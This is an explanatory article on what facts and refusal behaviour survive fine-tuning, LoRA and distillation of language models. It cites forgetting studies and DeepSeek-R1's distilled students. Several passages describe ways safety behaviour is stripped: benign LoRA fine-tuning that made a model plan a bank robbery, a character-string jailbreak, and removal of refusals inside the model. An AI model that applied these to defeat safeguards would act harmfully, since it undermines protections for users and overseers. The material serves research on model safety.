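# What knowledge and safety behaviour survive fine-tuning and distillation of foundation models

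## Two ways to build one model from another

Fine-tuning and distillation both build a new artificial intelligence model from an existing one. Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on new data. Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first. Both cost far less than training a large model from scratch, so most models in use were built from other models by one of these methods, and often by both. The existing model has learned facts, and it also declines certain requests, handles political subjects in a particular way and favours some values over others. How much of this the new model keeps depends on the method used.

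A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model computes the probabilities using billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion weights. Some makers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the models. These are called open-weight models. A downstream developer is someone who builds a model or product from another organisation's model.

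Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build on, and their makers train them in stages. The first stage trains the model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. A base model already contains most of the facts that the finished product will use, but it continues text rather than answering people, so it may follow a question with more questions. In the later stages, known as post-training, the maker trains the base model on examples of good answers and often on judgements about which of two answers is better. This produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, which answers "I can't fulfill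 that request" when a user asks for instructions on robbing a bank.

Refusal is mostly a product of post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, sent 100 harmful prompts to several versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The base model opened that way 21% of the time, and the Instruct version did so 98% of the time. They also swapped internal states between matched true and false statements to locate where the model stores facts such as which country a city is in. Unlike refusal, these locations were nearly the same in the base and aligned versions. Some aligned models refuse much less often. In a test in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of a harmful benchmark, so a developer who starts from that model has little refusal behaviour to preserve.

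### Fine-tuning

Suppose a hospital has a few thousand questions, each with an answer that its doctors approve. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it and $\theta$ for the weights. Fine-tuning looks for weights that make this loss small:

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

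The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the approved answer. The whole expression is the negative log-likelihood of the local data. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. For each small batch of examples, the training software calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then changes it slightly in that direction.

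The loss formula has no term for preserving what the model could already do. A fact, a refusal or a political norm that the local data never touch survives only as far as the weight updates happen to leave it alone. Developers can add data or extra loss terms to protect it, but ordinary fine-tuning includes neither.

Full fine-tuning nudges every weight. The practical trouble, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, pointed out, is that each new task then produces another complete model: for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, another 350 gigabytes to store. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where the original model multiplies an input $v$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted one computes

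$$h = W_0 v + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A v$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, the rank $r$ is the narrow dimension they share, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 of its numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains two smaller matrices, a $B$ of 4096 × 16 and an $A$ of 16 × 4096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the start of training. After training, the developer can keep the two small matrices in a separate file, or add their product to $W_0$ and run the model as fast as before. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

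A model can lose its safety behaviour even when its original weights are frozen, because its output depends on the sum of the original and added weights, and the added weights can cancel the effect of the original ones. A Llama model that Cao and colleagues tested answered the bank-robbery request with a plan after 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Freezing does make the change reversible, since removing the added weights restores the original model.

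LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning while changing the model's weights differently. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learned small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning did when it was applied to all the weight matrices, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Equal performance on the fine-tuning task is therefore weak evidence that the two methods have the same side effects, such as the loss of refusals.

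### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noted that the probabilities an image classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, which shows which things it treats as similar. They trained a small network, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities of a large one, the teacher. In one run, they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a single number that biased it against that answer. It had learned about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits.

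With language models the student may get text alone or the probabilities behind it, and either model may write the text. In sequence distillation the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as if a person had written them. With $p_S$ for the student's probabilities and $\hat{y}$ for the teacher's answer:

$$L_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = -\sum_{x} \sum_{t} \log p_S(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

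This is the fine-tuning loss with $\hat{y}$ in place of $y$. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but this would require a sum over every sentence the teacher could produce, so they used a single high-scoring sentence instead. For German to English, that sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet their best student lost little quality and ran ten times faster than its teacher. The method needs only text, so it works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, cite DeepSeek-R1 as a current example of distillation, since its Chinese maker trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning.

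Logit distillation has the student match the teacher's probability for every possible next token $a$, at every position of a given text:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \sum_{a} p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The innermost sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which in practice usually means having access to its weights. In the basic form of the method, both models must also share a vocabulary.

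A student that trains on somebody else's text has a weakness in use, because it then continues its own text, mistakes included. One early slip puts it in a position that the training text never covered, and errors pile up. To cure this, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the answers and the teacher supply probabilities along them:

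$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages over prompts and over the student's own answers, and $D$ measures disagreement between the two models. With the KL divergence as above ("forward"), the student has to cover everything the teacher might plausibly write. Reverse KL swaps the two models in the formula and penalises the student mainly for tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having each of your own moves graded. In the Qwen team's figures, on-policy distillation also took about a tenth of the processor time of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). It brought a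 small model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition test in 1,800 hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours.

### What one token shows

In a simplified example, a user asks how to pick a lock, and the answer can open with only three tokens: "Sorry" (a refusal follows), "Here" (instructions follow) or "That" (as in "That depends on whose lock it is"). The table gives the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each token, and how much each form of distillation pushes the student's raw scores up or down in one training step, before any scaling.

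| Opening token | Teacher | Student | Sequence: teacher wrote "Sorry" | Logit: full distribution | On-policy: student wrote "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Here | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| That | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The single word "Sorry" doesn't show whether the teacher refuses this request 60% of the time or always. The sequence step pushes "Sorry" up hard and every other word down, including "That", where the student already agreed with the teacher. With the full distribution, the push on each word equals the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.4 for "Sorry", −0.4 for "Here" and 0 for "That". The KL divergence here is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.40.

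Over enough samples from this spot, the sequence pushes would average out to the logit column. In that sense, as Thinking Machines notes, sampled text and full probabilities serve the same objective. But the same spot rarely recurs in a training set, since almost every text is unique a few tokens into an answer. And if the developer keeps only the teacher's most likely answer, "Here" may never appear.

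The last column assumes a common shortcut, in which the teacher returns only its probability for the token that the student wrote. The score is log 0.3 − log 0.7 = −0.85, so the step makes "Here" less likely, but the score doesn't show which token should replace it. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the other tokens then rise in proportion to the student's own probabilities. In the example, "Sorry" therefore rises twice as much as "That", although the teacher considers it six times as likely. If the student had given "Sorry" almost no probability, the step would barely have raised it.

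### Whose weights, whose text

Fine-tuning starts from all the original weights, so the model can initially do everything the original could. Training then changes some of that behaviour, on purpose or by accident. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, without copying the teacher's weights. It passes on only the behaviour that appears in the teacher's responses to prompts the developer chose. If those prompts are all about accounting, the responses won't include the teacher's refusal to explain bomb-making.

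A teacher can show a student information about things missing from the student's training examples, as it did with 3s in the digit experiment. What it shows also depends on the form of distillation. Mansurov and colleagues describe teacher-written text as carrying only the surface of the teacher's output, whereas logits expose the probabilities at every position. In their experiments, a refusal that the teacher gave only when a trigger word appeared reached students mainly through logits.

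The student, meanwhile, keeps its own starting weights, with its own facts and frequently its own refusals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used students that were all aligned beforehand, for instance Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its teacher. If such a student refuses a request after distillation, the refusal may come from the teacher or may be left over from the student's earlier training. A test of the finished student cannot separate the two. (How much of its own refusal a student keeps varies with the chat template, the control tokens that mark the user's turn and the assistant's turn.)

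In practice, the two routes overlap. Alpaca's answers came from a larger model, so fine-tuning on Alpaca is also sequence distillation. Budathoki and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a fine-tuning method. Two of the aligned models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, had already been post-trained by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. For any derived model, knowing where its starting weights and training text came from is more useful than classifying it as fine-tuned or distilled.

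### Where moderation sits

A refusal in a chat product can come from a system prompt or a filter rather than from the model's weights. A system prompt is a block of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the company running the product places before every conversation. It can tell the model to avoid a topic such as election forecasts. Filters are separate programs that read the user's message or the model's answer and can block it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's Moderation are classifiers suited to that job. A filter works regardless of the model's weights, but a system prompt depends on them for its effect. Du and colleagues cite work in which safety prompts shifted a model's internal state in the same direction that a refusal does.

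A developer who downloads a model gets its weights but not the maker's system prompt or filters, and has to write or choose replacements. So a model that refuses a question on its maker's website but answers it on a private computer may have the same weights in both places. In distillation through a company's service, the developer collects text that was generated with the company's system prompt and filters in place. A student model trained on that text could in principle absorb their effects into its weights.

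### Measuring refusal

Most experiments on refusal measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Many papers call it attack success rate. Researchers give the model a fixed list of requests, such as the 520 in the AdvBench benchmark, and have a judge label each answer. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person. A model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible result, so careful studies also count refusals of harmless requests.

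Cao and colleagues had two language models judge whether each answer was a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance, or incoherent text. Compliance meant any substantive attempt at the request, even a partial one with warnings attached. Because there were four labels, refusal and compliance rates need not add up to 100%. Similarly, the base model that opened with a refusal phrase 21% of the time did not necessarily give a criminal useful help in the other 79% of its answers. For the seven main models and their LoRA versions, the two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. They agreed 93.3% of the time for fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent.

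Judges often agree much less. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same answers, obtained with an attack that appends a computed string of characters to the request. Of 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier flagged 1.9% as harmful, OpenAI Moderation flagged 7.7%, and a researcher labelling by hand flagged 5.0%. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of harm, as the HarmBench classifier did not flag most of the fake news and fake reviews. Some comes from error. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 answers that the researcher did not, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The cut-off also affects the result. When one judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6% over the two models tested, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.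 *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges also overrate answers that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop.

Compliance rates also depend on the benchmark and the judge. Budathoki and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 2.98% of the requests in AdvBench, 7.25% in JailbreakBench, 12.18% in HarmBench and 26.72% in SORRY-Bench. Each benchmark contains different requests, and the study used Llama Guard to judge responses to the first two but the benchmarks' own judges for the other two. A compliance rate therefore means little unless the benchmark and judge are named, and a before-and-after comparison within one study is more reliable than any comparison across studies.

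The size of a difference also matters, because a change of tens of points will probably survive a change of judge, while a change of two or three may come from the judge. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared found that removing refusal inside the model did more damage than the character-string attack, by 58 to 91 points. But two of the judges disagreed about which of two models better resisted the string attack, when the human labels put those models less than a point apart.

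## What knowledge survives fine-tuning on local data

A model fine-tuned on one subject often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 points lower than the models they came from on general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages. On questions that called for both mathematics and a set answer format, one model's mathematical accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0% after fine-tuning, but the model no longer kept to the format. Other experiments have found hardly any loss. Much of the difference depends on how the developer trains the model and what the new data contain, and some of the knowledge that seems lost is still in the weights.

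### Why new training changes old answers

A model doesn't keep each fact in its own set of weights. Many facts share the same weights, so a training step that improves one answer also moves others. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out the effect in a very small network. Each question, such as the hometown of a named person, enters the network as a list of numbers called a key. The keys partly overlap, because all questions about hometowns look alike, and $\alpha$ is the strength of that overlap. The network turns the key into an internal state $h$ and reads the answer from it. While the network trains on $n$ new facts, the internal state of an old fact $a$ moves at the rate

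$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $k_b^\top k_a$ measures how far the key of new fact $b$ overlaps with the key of the old one, $\delta_b$ is the direction that would increase the error on the new fact, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of these directions. The directions largely cancel if the new answers have nothing in common, but otherwise every old answer shifts the same way. Training on the hometowns of thousands of Kenyans would push all the old answers towards Kenyan towns, including those about Canadians.

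### Measuring the loss

The usual test runs the same benchmark before and after training and compares the averages. An average can hide a lot, because a model that forgets one president and learns another gets the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that ran out. Two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting" with no knowledge involved. For questions with $k$ options and average accuracies $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$, they therefore subtracted the share expected by chance:

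$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}})$$

On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, this correction is 2 points.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, mostly public releases such as Qwen2.5 and its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder. Forgetting was mostly low or moderate (10% to 20% of questions). Teaching base models to follow instructions caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. Forgetting was milder than in most academic experiments, but these models came from well-equipped companies, and a small team's first attempt may go worse.

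A developer can also measure forgetting from the model's probabilities instead of its answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data. In several experiments they measured it by the loss on the kind of text the model was originally trained on, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text. Measuring loss can detect damage that no benchmark covers, but it doesn't show which facts the model has lost.

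### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Many developers expect LoRA to protect a model's old knowledge because it leaves the original weights frozen. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the standard early test of this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either question-and-answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

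After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the old tests. LoRA at a high rank of 256 solved 22.4% of the problems and scored 61.7% on the old tests. After training on raw mathematical text, the two methods scored almost the same on the old tests (61.6% for LoRA and 61.3% for full fine-tuning), but full fine-tuning learned far more, with a best score of 29.3% on word problems against LoRA's 20.3%. LoRA compared best with full fine-tuning when the training data was programming questions with answers. There, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and forgot less.

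A model that learns less will usually forget less, so these results don't settle whether LoRA itself protects anything. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, it forgot more than full fine-tuning. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

More recent tests are less favourable to LoRA. When Marek and colleagues switched the training of a model with 205 million weights from general web text to mathematics, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new answers with each method, and the model learned almost the same number either way. After full fine-tuning, it could no longer correctly answer 46.5% of the medical exam questions it had previously got right, compared with 50.4% after LoRA.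 On a common-sense test, the figures were 19.8% and 19.9%.

LoRA's added matrices can also store only a limited number of facts, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that this limit rises with the rank. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA training uses far less than the rank the developer sets, especially when that rank is high. This underuse may contribute to both weak learning and forgetting. On this evidence, LoRA is a reasonable way to save memory, but developers who use it still have to test for forgetting.

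### Learning from examples or from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on approved answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use as the new tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost almost no performance on the benchmarks, while the supervised ones had lost a good deal, most of all in mathematics.

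Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the other 0.6 on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers raises their probabilities in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. If the training set only contains answer B, supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of B towards 1. Both models then answer correctly every time, but the reverse KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

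To test this idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothes. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. They also calculated which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original state. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the divergence matters more than the training method.

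Fine-tuning can move a model further from its original behaviour even when every training answer is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that fitting the style of correct examples can shift the boundary between previously learned answers. Training a model on its own answers avoids some of this change. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found severe forgetting when the model wrote all its training answers once, before training began, but less when it wrote new ones before each pass through the data.

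The main objection to these comparisons is that their learning rates may have been too high. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations from patient notes. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on general tests of instruction-following, arithmetic and programming. At 0.000001, the medical average was only slightly lower, at 53.4%, while the general average was much higher, at 69.2%. The lowest rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for supervised training of language models was 0.00001, ten times the lower of these two rates.

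Overly aggressive supervised training therefore probably explains part of the gap they found, but not all of it, because their reinforcement learning runs used similarly high learning rates and caused little forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods in released reasoning models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) supports the original finding on the same Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

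Reinforcement learning has a more basic limit for local facts, because it can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that has never seen a hospital's internal dosing rule is unlikely to guess it, so there will probably be no correct answer to reward.

### Knowledge that is hidden rather than lost

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the fact in its weights. Harmon and colleagues describe programming models that respond to a question about a US president with an answer followed by code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped, so at least part of the problem was in retrieving the knowledge.

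In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting using invented people, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

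To test whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts the retraining had not repeated. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model had kept the facts but stopped using them for that task. Similarly, ten examples were enough to restore a Llama model's lost refusals. Freezing the lowest layers of the network during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while none of the other methods they tried exceeded 22%.

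Hidden facts can even return without retraining on old material. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts first collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The collapse comes from the common shift in the equation above. Language models rescale their internal states to a fixed size, so as the common part grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, this shrinking makes its answers about them worse too, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss.

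Whether the old facts recover depends on the new data. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model that had already learned many real facts, on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, and the old facts came back. When they used real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered, because a product's type gives a clue to its maker and the shift remained useful. Most local data are probably more like the products, since hospital records and company manuals contain many regularities.

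Even then, most of the old facts were still in the weights. Removing a single direction from each matrix of weight changes restored recall of most of them at once, though it also lowered recall of the new facts. A developer who sees recall of old facts drop suddenly early in training should therefore briefly retrain the model on old material before concluding that it has lost the knowledge, though a slow decline over a long run is more worrying.

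### Facts the model never knew

Local data often contain facts that were not in the original training text. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of such facts in a fine-tuning set and then tested the model on questions it had to answer from memory. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them. A developer could stop training early to avoid the false answers, but the model would then not learn many of the new facts.

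*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. One is that a model given an unfamiliar question imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar training examples. The other is that the new answers become more probable in all contexts, even unrelated ones. The second effect looks very much like the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe, although they studied lost facts rather than invented ones.

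The new facts in a document also tend to be concentrated in a few words. Lin and colleagues found that their models already predicted most tokens in the medical training text confidently. The difficult tokens included details such as the number in a drug conversion factor. Because difficult tokens cause the largest updates, Lin and colleagues gave them less weight in the loss. At the higher learning rate, this raised the general score from 38.1% to 50.2%, while the medical score fell only from 55.8% to 54.2%.

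Playing down difficult tokens is a good trade for a calculation task, but it's risky for a developer whose main aim is to teach the details in those tokens. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) raises this objection and proves that the forgetting caused by one step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. The bound is highest early in training, when the model is still getting the new material wrong. The paper proposes taking smaller steps while the loss is high and larger ones later, without changing the weight of any token within a batch.

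### Continued pretraining on a large corpus

A developer with billions of tokens of local text can use continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict raw text, as in its first stage of training. This is the usual way to add a language. Biderman and colleagues found that continued pretraining caused less forgetting than question-and-answer training, even though it used far more data. The mathematical corpus caused the least forgetting, and they note that it consists mostly of English sentences, which may reinforce what the model already knows. A corpus in another language would do this less, so the result may not apply to adding a language.

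Marek and colleagues studied a change of language directly, though their models had only 6 million weights, making them more than a thousand times smaller than an 8B model. They trained two models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on old text. The model that had seen 20 tokens per weight in its original training improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per weight and had little capacity left, and every gain in Spanish came with some loss in English.

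A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them as capable as possible. If the storage estimate holds for larger models, the compact models that are cheapest for a local developer to run may also have the least spare capacity for learning another language.

The penalty that Marek and colleagues used is a form of replay, in which the model keeps practising old material while it learns the new:

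$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Downstream developers rarely have the original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced medical abstracts, stories and code that resembled its training text. Marek and colleagues used such text for replay while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing chips. Forgetting almost disappeared on three tests of science and general knowledge.

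The form of the penalty affects how much the model forgets. Training the model to match its original probabilities worked equally well on text it had written itself and on another model's public training data. Training on that public data as ordinary text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because it gave the model a second new body of text to learn.

LoRA can be enough for continued pretraining when there is less to learn. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated Gemma-3-1B with more recent knowledge and found that LoRA at a sufficient rank matched or slightly beat full training on questions about both before and after the model's original cut-off date. In the 20-billion-token runs by Biderman and colleagues, even rank 256 did much worse than full training. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of new material.

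### Knowledge removed before training

If fine-tuning often leaves old knowledge in place, developers who don't want a model to know something have reason to keep it out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

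The result fits the experiments on hidden knowledge. A safeguard added after pretraining may only block access to facts that are still in the weights, and a little training can restore that access. If the facts were filtered out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to teach them from scratch, which is slow but could still work with enough data and computing power.

Filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Putting information in the prompt is also useful for harmless local facts. A hospital can supply the relevant page of its guidelines this way without changing the model's weights.

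## What knowledge passes from teacher to student

A small student model can learn from a large teacher model how to work through hard problems, but it learns far fewer of the teacher's facts. What it learns depends mostly on the developer's prompts to the teacher and on the student's existing knowledge. DeepSeek's six distilled models, released in January 2025 with their teacher, R1, are a well-documented example.

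### How DeepSeek made its six students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek first collected questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. A version of R1 from partway through its training then wrote several answers to each question. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before it answers. This working, known as a chain of thought, often includes checks and changes of approach.

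DeepSeek kept only answers with correct results. It checked some with fixed rules and used its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. Where it checked only the result, an answer with a wrong step could still pass. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples.

DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from data used for DeepSeek-V3. The full collection held 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics accounted for 395,285 of the examples, programming for 211,129 and science for only 10,124. The general examples were short, so they made up 22% of the collection but only 6% of its tokens.

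Finally, DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on the collection for two or three passes. Five were base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, including two Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the sixth was the aligned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the students afterwards. R1 had a final training stage that covered helpfulness and harmlessness, but the students' reasoning examples date from before it.

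The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. The GPT-4o results are for OpenAI's May 2024 version, which did not write long chains of thought.

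| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
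| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model for the smallest student, solved 60% of MATH-500 before distillation. DeepSeek measured 83.9% afterwards, though the two teams may not have tested in the same way. DeepSeek also trained the 32B Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled student's 72.6% and 57.2%. The student therefore learned something from the teacher's text that the base model did not learn through reinforcement learning alone.

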